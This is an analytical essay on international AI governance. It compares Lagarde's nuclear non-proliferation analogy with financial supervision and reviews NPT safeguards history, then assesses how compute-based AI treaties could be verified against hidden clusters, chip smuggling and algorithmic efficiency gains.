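Lagarde had been arguing for cooperation between rivals for at least a year before Venice. *Drawing a common map* (Lagarde, 2025), a speech she gave at China's central bank in Beijing on 11 June 2025, was about trade and did not mention AI. In it, she compared two periods of economic tension. Between the world wars, countries without strong alliances turned to trade barriers, and the volume of world trade fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933. When the postwar system of fixed exchange rates broke down in 1971, the main trading countries were also Cold War allies, so they had a strategic reason to settle their differences and did so within months.

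She concluded that countries should cooperate "even in the face of geopolitical differences". The history she cited is less encouraging. Cooperation broke down between the wars, when alliances were weak, and survived the shock of 1971 because the countries involved were allies. She told her hosts that today's big trading partners often are not allies. China and the United States have no shared security interest like the one that brought Western finance ministers together in 1971. In Beijing, she explained why rivals should cooperate but gave no example of rivals who had done so.

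In her Bologna lecture of March 2026, Lagarde cited Cold War arms control as a precedent for international cooperation. She also discussed the interwar years again, arguing that the crash of 1929 grew into the Great Depression partly because no international framework was left to coordinate a response. She may well have added the arms control comparison to her speeches because the interwar example did not include a framework that worked. This is an inference from the order of her arguments, as she has not explained the choice.

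Breeden had nearly the same worries as Lagarde but did not mention treaties. She wanted central banks to use the results of AI security institutes, the government bodies that test new models, and to work through the Financial Stability Board and the G7. Much of her speech was about recovery. She noted that customers of a failed bank have deposit insurance and asked whether cyberattacks need something similar, such as systems that let one bank take over another's basic services. Ukraine's banks began a programme of that kind in 2022. She also asked what would happen if the next surprise put the latest capabilities in the hands of "bad actors", and wanted to plan for that possibility, whereas Lagarde wanted rules that might prevent it.

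The difference may partly reflect their positions. Britain has its own AI Security Institute, which had tested an earlier version of Mythos, while European institutions had struggled to get access. A deputy governor is also expected to be more practical and less sweeping than the president of the ECB.

### The model her own profession built

Breeden's approach draws on a system that central bankers know well, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The committee dates from 1974, when the failure of Herstatt, a German bank, left foreign banks without payments they were owed. It brings together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the euro area. The committee has no legal power. Its members negotiate a standard, such as the minimum capital a bank must hold against its loans, and each then puts it into national law. Since 2012, teams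 from other members have checked whether those laws match the standard and published a grade.

The Financial Stability Board does related work across the whole financial system. The G20 countries set it up in 2009, after the global financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and the bodies that write financial standards. Its charter creates no legal obligations, but its members agree to let the others review them. Countries have practical reasons to cooperate with both bodies. A bank that wants to open in New York or Frankfurt needs a home supervisor that the local authorities trust, and investors charge more to lend to banks from countries with weak rules.

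The system has had only partial success. Basel standards gave most of the world a common way to measure bank capital, but the version in force before 2008 let banks enter the crisis with far too little capital. The standards are also non-binding, and governments follow them quite well until their own banks complain. In 2014 reviewers graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, and the EU kept some of the exceptions they had criticised. It later postponed new rules on banks' trading until 2027, largely because the United States had not adopted its own version.

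*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, proposed a similar system. An international organisation would set minimum standards and certify countries, rather than companies, based on whether their regulators enforced them. Members could then refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to them. This would give the system more force than Basel's, because a country with a bad grade would lose trade. However, it would cover only civilian AI, and it would work only if the largest markets joined and were willing to refuse imports.

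Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, borrowed from finance in their 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The AI Power Paradox*. They proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, to watch for dangers from AI and coordinate national regulators when something went wrong. But they thought the financial and nuclear models served different purposes, and that the board would not be enough. They also wanted a scientific panel to advise governments, and something closer to arms control between the United States and China.

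Lagarde could have asked for a board of this kind, and few people would have had more authority to do so. Existing bodies were also already working on AI. On 10 June, a week before her speech, the Financial Stability Board opened a consultation on how financial firms should adopt AI. On the day she spoke, the G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to look further into AI's risks, including those to finance, and asked the group's cyber experts to share more information. These efforts deal mostly with the financial firms that use AI, and much less with the companies that develop it.

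### Why nuclear treaties?

The financial model has clear advantages. Rivals already attend the meetings, work can start without any parliament ratifying anything, and members can revise a standard as the technology changes. The ECB's cyber test is also encouraging, because banks spent much more on security when supervisors merely watched them closely. But those supervisors could have ordered changes if the banks had ignored them. Most countries have no authority with similar powers over AI developers, so there would often be nobody to enforce an international standard. Basel is also slow. Members agreed the main part of their post-crisis rules in 2010 and were still putting the last pieces into law 15 years later. Breeden cited measurements suggesting that in 2024 the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months.

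The case for a nuclear model depends on how much harm a single exception can do. A country that lets its banks hold slightly too little capital usually causes limited damage, which takes years to appear. But if one country allows the release of a model that can break into any bank, every bank in the world is exposed at once, including those in countries that followed the rules. Partial compliance could then be disastrous, so the obligations would need to cover almost every country, with some way of checking that states keep them. Checking AI models as inspectors check uranium would be hard, and may not be possible.

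Lagarde may have reasoned this way, though she is not reported to have said so explicitly in Venice. There are simpler explanations, which are also inferences about her motives. She may have chosen nuclear weapons because three heads of state and an audience interested in work would understand the reference at once, while few of them would have been moved by a reference to the Basel Committee. She may also have wanted an example of states that acted before the worst had happened. The Basel Committee was set up after the collapse of Herstatt and the Financial Stability Board after the crash of 2008, whereas the Cold War agreements aimed to prevent a nuclear war that had not happened.

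Lagarde's requests were closer to financial supervision than her nuclear comparison implies. Her Bologna code of conduct includes openness and incident procedures, the sort of work that supervisors in Basel already do. These measures don't require a treaty or a ban on new holders of the technology.

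## How did nuclear non-proliferation work, and how well did it hold?

The Cold War agreements that Lagarde invoked centre on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and dozens of other countries signed it on 1 July 1968, and it came into force in 1970. It has 191 member states, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Governments later added export rules and tougher inspections. Washington and Moscow limited their own arsenals through separate agreements.

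### The bargain, article by article

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. The five nuclear-weapon states are the United States, Russia (which took over the Soviet Union's place), Britain, France and China. Changing the definition would require an amendment, which any of the five can block. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

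Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a non-nuclear state make them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or acquire them. Article III requires those members to accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for, monitors and inspects their nuclear material. The article also forbids all members from exporting such material, or equipment designed to make it, to a non-nuclear state unless the material is under safeguards.

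In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and directs members to share equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all members, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The departing member has to explain its reasons to the UN Security Council but doesn't need permission.

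Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Inspectors can check whether a country has moved plutonium out of a store. But Article VI sets no deadline and no number of warheads, so a nuclear-weapon state can keep its arsenal for decades and argue that it has complied. The other members had some leverage at first because the treaty was due for renewal after 25 years, but they gave it up in May 1995 by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely. Non-nuclear states have complained of unequal treatment ever since, and an AI agreement that only kept out new holders would invite the same complaint.

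A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Article IV therefore allows a country to build much of what it needs for a weapon, under inspection, before giving notice that it will leave the treaty.

### Counting the material

Safeguards are possible because bombs need materials that are very hard to make. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). To obtain 25 kg of it, a country has to process at least three and a half tonnes of natural uranium. Most countries enrich uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. The alternative is plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel. Extracting it requires reprocessing, a chemical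 treatment of spent fuel so radioactive that workers have to handle it by remote control.

Both routes need specialised plants, and both leave traces that a laboratory can detect on a cotton swab. If someone takes a kilogram of plutonium from a store, the store is also a kilogram short, whereas copying a file of AI parameters leaves the original in place.

A country begins by sending the IAEA the design of each nuclear facility and a report of the material in it. The operator then keeps books, much as a bank does. At the end of each accounting period, the inspectors work out one figure:

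material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Inspectors compare the operator's records with the country's reports, count containers, weigh and measure some of them, and send samples to laboratories. They use seals and cameras so that they don't have to measure everything again at the next visit. They also look for deception, and the IAEA's safeguards glossary lists examples such as falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another site during an inspection.

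The amount of material unaccounted for is rarely zero, because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks in the pipes. The IAEA therefore judges the size of a gap against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. Inspectors check a material more often if a country could quickly turn it into weapon parts.

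| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make weapon parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds, 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs.

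The thresholds are open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes the physicist Ed Lyman's explanation that a significant quantity is roughly enough for one bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites a study in which the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, argued that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large, or about 1 kg for plutonium. A country building its first bomb would probably need closer to the official amount, because using less takes a more sophisticated design, but the IAEA can't be sure how good a country's designers are.

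Large plants are harder to monitor. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A measurement error of just 1 per cent could put the plant's records off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody had stolen anything. Because accounting alone can't show whether plutonium has been stolen, inspectors at such a plant have to rely heavily on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

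Inspectors also cannot stop a country from breaking its agreement. The IAEA's board of 35 states can report a violation to the Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto. Inspections do offer a good chance of early warning, and the IAEA hopes that the risk of detection will deter governments.

The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at some 1,300 sites in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The five nuclear-weapon states have much lighter obligations than other states. They offer the IAEA a list of facilities, and it chooses which to inspect.

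### What India and Iraq changed

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful explosion. It had never joined the NPT, so the test did not break the treaty, but it showed that civilian nuclear trade could lead to a bomb.

Some exporters had been meeting since 1971 under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to agree which goods they should sell only under safeguards. After the Indian test, seven suppliers went further and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They included the United States, the Soviet Union and France, although France did not join the NPT until 1992. The group published its first guidelines in 1978. These now cover both nuclear equipment and dual-use goods, which are ordinary industrial products that could help a weapons programme. One of the stricter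 rules, reproduced by the Turkish research centre EDAM (2012), is that suppliers should not sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to a country unless it belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it.

The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. But the group's rules are voluntary, and in 2008 its members, at American urging, exempted India from the requirement to put all its nuclear activities under safeguards. This gave India access to much of the nuclear trade that Article IV offers as a reward for joining the treaty, even though India had not joined. A private smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan also evaded the rules, selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

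Iraq exposed a weakness in the inspections. The country belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites without finding anything seriously wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret enrichment programme, some of it at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been visiting for years. Iraq's nuclear accounts had balanced because they left out the secret material and equipment.

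The IAEA responded by checking whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a further, voluntary agreement. Countries that adopt it report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and centrifuge factories. Inspectors can also visit places not declared as nuclear sites, often with a day's notice or less.

The protocol lets the IAEA conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, which ordinary safeguards cannot establish. According to a European Union statement on the IAEA's work in 2025, the agency had reached that conclusion for 75 countries and was evaluating 63 more. The stronger inspections were therefore in force in 138 countries, well over two-thirds of the treaty's members. But a government that wants to hide nuclear activity can decline to sign the protocol. It also took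 nearly three decades, a war and an embarrassing discovery to get this far.

### Limits on the superpowers' own weapons

None of this limited how many warheads the United States and the Soviet Union could build. The world's stockpile grew from under 40,000 warheads in 1970, when the NPT came into force, to about 70,000 in 1986.

The two governments limited their own arsenals through arms control agreements. The first, in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers and restricted defences against missiles. A 1987 treaty abolished a class of medium-range missiles. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The governments checked each other's compliance without the IAEA, at first mainly with satellites and later also by sending inspectors to each other's bases.

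These were deals between near equals. Each side accepted limits because the other did, and could build more weapons if the other cheated. Under the NPT, by contrast, most members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons while five kept theirs. In Bologna, Lagarde praised "trust but verify", a phrase Ronald Reagan made famous in missile talks with Moscow.

Non-proliferation and disarmament depend on each other through Article VI. Non-nuclear states are more likely to tolerate the unequal treaty if the nuclear powers are reducing their arsenals, as Washington and Moscow did on a large scale after 1986. By January 2026 the world total had fallen to an estimated 12,187 warheads, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its annual survey.

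### How many countries got the bomb?

Since the treaty came into force, nuclear weapons have spread far more slowly than President John F. Kennedy feared. In March 1963 he said he was haunted by the possibility that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Four countries had them in 1963, and China followed in 1964. Nine have them in 2026: the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

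Kennedy's remark is a poor measure of the treaty's effect, however. He was warning of a danger to build support for a ban on nuclear tests, and many countries that could have built a bomb might never have wanted one. The record of the countries that joined is a better test. North Korea is the only one known to have joined the NPT and later built a nuclear weapon. Iraq and Libya tried and failed. Even this record makes the treaty look somewhat more effective than it was, because the governments most determined to have a bomb tended to stay out.

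India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it does not bind them. The IAEA inspects only particular facilities and materials there, under separate agreements.

South Africa's white minority government secretly built six bombs, dismantled them as apartheid was ending, and joined the NPT in 1991. The treaty probably wasn't why it disarmed, since the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, and the government may not have wanted to leave the weapons to its successors. But the treaty gave South Africa a way to show that it had disarmed. Inspectors spent about two years checking old production records against the remaining nuclear material, with the government's full cooperation.

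Belarus joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state in 1993, and Kazakhstan and Ukraine did so in 1994. All three still had Soviet warheads on their territory, which they finished sending to Russia by the end of 1996. In 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders. Russia violated that assurance in 2014 and again in 2022, when it launched a full-scale invasion.

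Inspections in North Korea caught a discrepancy, much as intended, but did not stop the country from building a bomb. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, and when inspections began in 1992, laboratory samples did not match its account of how much plutonium it had separated. It announced its withdrawal the next year, then suspended it one day before it was due to take effect. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. SIPRI estimates that it now has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more. The other members have never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid, so the UN still counts it among the treaty's 191 members.

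### The treaty or American protection?

Historians and political scientists disagree about why so few countries built the bomb. The historian Francis Gavin argued in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that the United States used tools such as alliances, arms sales, threats and sanctions to try to keep even its friends from getting nuclear weapons. On this view, the treaty was one tool among many, and perhaps not the most important.

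In South Korea, American pressure mattered more than the NPT. When the United States withdrew about 20,000 of its troops in 1971, President Park Chung-hee feared that the rest would follow and began a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials found out and warned that South Korea could lose the alliance. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and dropped a plan to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The pressure worked because South Korea had American protection to lose. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2014) found, across many countries, that those with a promise of defence from a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to seek nuclear weapons of their own.

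American protection can't fully explain why countries have gone without nuclear weapons, because it covers only about thirty of them. Sweden was outside NATO and had a well-advanced weapons programme, yet it gave up the programme and signed the NPT in 1968. Some historians argue that Sweden expected American help anyway. Inspections can also calm rivalries between neighbours. Without them, a government that suspects its neighbour may start a weapons programme as a precaution, and the neighbour may then do the same.

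Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to isolate the treaty's effect in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Countries with little interest in nuclear weapons are the most likely to join, so the treaty would seem effective even if it did nothing. After adjusting for this, Fuhrmann and Lupu still found that members were less likely to pursue a bomb. The adjustment requires measuring how much a government wanted nuclear weapons before it joined, which is hard, and only a few dozen countries have ever seriously considered building them. Their result is decent evidence that the treaty mattered, but it doesn't show precisely how much.

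American protection was probably decisive for the allies most able to build a bomb, such as West Germany, Japan and South Korea. With Soviet or Chinese missiles pointed at them, they probably would not have relied on the treaty and its inspections alone. For most other countries, the treaty probably did more than protection, by making nuclear trade conditional on inspection and giving each government some evidence of what its neighbours were doing.

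Events in Europe may soon test whether an ally's nuclear protection keeps capable countries from building their own bombs. If it does, doubts about the American promise should increase their interest in building them. SIPRI reports that several European countries, including Germany, indicated in 2025 that they wanted to supplement American nuclear protection with similar arrangements with France and Britain. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that France was already discussing this. Asking France for protection is a much smaller step than building a bomb, and it suggests that these countries still prefer to rely on another country's weapons.

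### Arms control runs out

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, four months before Lagarde's speech. Together the two countries hold about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads. SIPRI expects both to deploy more in the years ahead and the long decline in the world total to reverse.

Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for another year while the two sides explored a new agreement. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Russia and China regretted that the United States had failed to take up such opportunities. The United States wants talks that include China, whose arsenal SIPRI puts at about 620 warheads and calls the fastest-growing in the world. A Chinese official replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others,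 and that China had no interest in joining. An agreement between two rivals is much harder to replace when a third country has to join and thinks it is too far behind to accept limits.

NPT members review the treaty roughly every five years. Their conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without a joint statement, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. The draft statement had shrunk from 13 pages to eight. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments that would have bound them. The United Nations account says the cuts included a call for a successor to New START and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. The draft also lost a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control and measures on the risks of new technologies.

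The final obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball, the Americans insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

The treaty's legal obligations still apply after a failed conference. Kimball (2026) observes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that members still express strong support for the treaty but do little to act on it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume other countries would keep their side of the bargain if the nuclear powers neglected theirs.

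### The war on Iran

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970, and in 2025 it had a large enrichment programme under inspection. On 12 June that year, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites there on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and later withdrew its inspectors.

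Until then, inspectors knew fairly exactly how much enriched uranium Iran had. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on the day of the first attack Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60 per cent, that uranium would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Shafaq News, citing Reuters, reports an IAEA estimate that the uranium would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

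Nobody outside Iran has been able to check that stock since. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the four Western governments that pressed Iran at the IAEA in November complained that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge". Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record that seals, cameras and repeated visits provide. By then the gap in the record had lasted 17 months, while the IAEA estimates that turning enriched uranium of this kind into weapon parts takes one to three weeks. That estimate assumes that the necessary workshops exist. The bombing may have destroyed them, but the war has also left inspectors unable to check.

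Inspectors have also never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started that day. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Several attempts to restore inspections have failed. Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran ended the agreement that November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The week Lagarde spoke in Venice, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports. Visits to Iran's enrichment sites were a key part of the deal, according to ABC News' *UN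 nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026). Five months later, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power station.

Iran told the IAEA in November that it remained committed to safeguards but could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also worried that what inspectors learn might not stay confidential, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). These objections are convenient for a government that may be hiding uranium, but they point to a real weakness in safeguards, because an enemy could use a full declaration to choose targets.

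Other governments may conclude that a bomb would protect them better than the treaty does. Two nuclear-armed countries attacked Iran, which had stayed in the treaty and had no bomb, while North Korea, which left the treaty and built one, has not suffered a similar attack. The two cases differ in other ways too. North Korea could already devastate Seoul with ordinary artillery, and Iran had been enriching uranium well beyond the needs of its power station and obstructing inspectors. But a government that fears attack may care more about the outcomes than about which rules each country broke.

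Some Iranian politicians already want Iran to leave the NPT. Lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. In November, a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on the parliament's national security committee, said that Iran would not withdraw, citing guidance from more senior officials. According to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), an Egyptian report, he thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because announcing a withdrawal before then would only harm the country further.

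## What would an AI version control, and could anyone check it?

Before an IAEA inspector visits a site, governments have agreed which material to control, who must declare it, who may inspect it and what counts as a breach. The reports of Lagarde's speech contain no answers to these questions for AI, but other people have tried to answer them.

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for the most advanced AI. The agency would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The post did not say where to set that level. It also left open whether to measure capability or computing power, which is the hardest choice because counting machines requires quite different inspectors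 from testing what models can do.

Haydn Belfield's design is closer to what Lagarde reportedly asked for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises it as an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. Like most later designs, it starts with hardware.

### Counting chips

Advanced AI chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium. They are physical objects, they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements and lists the bottlenecks in chip production. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the special memory these processors need.

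A treaty could require the factory to record each chip's serial number and destination. Data centre owners would declare their chips to their own government, which would pass the list to an international agency, and inspectors would visit to count them. The nuclear accounting equation would apply almost unchanged. It would work even better for chips, because they can be counted individually and, unlike nuclear material, don't get stuck in pipes. A breach would be a gap in the count, an undeclared cluster of chips, or a training run bigger than the agreement allows.

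Checking the size of training runs is much harder than counting chips, because inspectors have to know what the chips are doing. Developers use the same chips to train models and to answer customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, a model produces answers and a program scores them, which from outside looks a lot like answering customers. Yonadav Shavit proposed one solution in 2023. During training, chips would occasionally log a fingerprint of the model, a short code computed from its parameters. The developer would later hand over a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat a small part of the run to see whether the results matched.

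*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to fingerprint all the data entering and leaving a cluster. The method does not need a processor that both sides trust, which helps because neither the United States nor China would want to rely on a monitoring chip that the other had built. It produces raw evidence of how a cluster used its computing power, but inspectors would still need other tools to decide whether that use was legal.

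Most of those tools are unfinished. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the international proposals depend on meters inside chips, cryptographic proof that training followed the rules, and ways to check both without exposing secrets. None of these yet works well enough for a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten reasonably suggest that inspectors could begin with cameras, power measurements and a permanent presence on site, and have the operator switch the chips off if they still had doubts. A shutdown is crude but easy to verify. It would also deprive a country of its data centre, so better tools would matter mostly by making an agreement less burdensome to keep.

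### Two very different designs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless development stops, published a draft treaty in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many. Developers could do runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations under monitoring, and any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI.

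Only four of the eight agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a limit on training. MIRI's limit is the lowest, one is ten times higher than MIRI's, and the other two are a thousand times higher. By comparison, critics of the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium differ from the agency's figure by a factor of about eight.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is less ambitious and closer to the NPT. It was written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper's non-proliferation part is mainly about terrorists and rogue states. Governments would license sales of advanced chips, check where the chips ended up, and have the chips confirm their own location. Companies would protect their models from theft and build in safeguards against misuse.

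Instead of relying on inspectors, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected each great power to hold back for fear that the others would sabotage any project that seemed likely to give its owner dominance. Iran objects to safeguards because an enemy can use a declaration to choose targets, and the threat of sabotage makes that objection quite serious for AI too. A government would be giving a list of its data centres to rivals who had said they might disable them. But the biggest sites are visible from space, so the list would mostly reveal the smaller ones.

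### Hidden and smuggled chips

An agency can inspect only the sites it knows about. Epoch AI has identified the data centres that house about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest but would still fail to account for about a million.

How easily a satellite can find a secret data centre depends mostly on how the site is cooled. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs rows of cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one of 100 fits in a shipping container. Joshua Clymer tested an image classifier on satellite pictures, and it detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample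 and missed every one below.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that sites with more than roughly 10,000 H100 chips can be reliably detected, provided nobody is deliberately hiding them. If someone is, they cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may well do better, since they can use informers and intercepted messages as well as satellites.

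Smuggling adds to the hidden stock. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Nvidia had long doubted such claims, but PBS News reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. He also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

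The best reply is that this trade grew up under a one-sided American ban, which the buyers' governments had little reason to enforce. A treaty that included China would give it a reason to enforce the controls, and tracking chips from the factory would stop most new ones from disappearing. The hidden stock would then stop growing, and would slowly break down and go out of date. This reply is partly right, but the number of chips a cheat needs is also falling.

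### A training run that keeps shrinking

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An H100 can theoretically do about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that it does 4×10^14 useful ones. Someone who wants to finish the run in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, then needs

10^26 ÷ (4×10^14 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 chips.

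A cluster of that size draws about 32 megawatts, and satellites would probably find it. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that rate continues, a cheat with access to the new methods would need far fewer chips each year to reach the same capability.

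| When the run starts | Operations needed | Chips for 90 days | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| One year later | 1.7×10^25 | 5,400 | 5 MW |
| Two years later | 2.8×10^24 | 900 | 0.9 MW |

On these assumptions, the cluster drops below 10,000 chips after about eight months. A cheat could hide it sooner by running fewer chips for longer. After one year, about 1,300 chips could finish the job in twelve months.

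The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall like this. The IAEA set the "significant quantity" of plutonium at 8 kg decades ago and still uses that figure. If the amount needed had fallen sixfold a year, 8 kg would have become about a gram within five years, and safeguards would have been unworkable.

The sixfold figure may be too high for a cheat with a small cluster. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. The threshold probably still fails over two years, because even 2.8×10^24 operations is a large run, but extrapolating the figure to a few dozen chips would be unwise.

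New evidence from Anthropic suggests that the starting point may already be too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, reports that he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in a single run. California and New York both use 10^26 as the threshold in their frontier AI laws.

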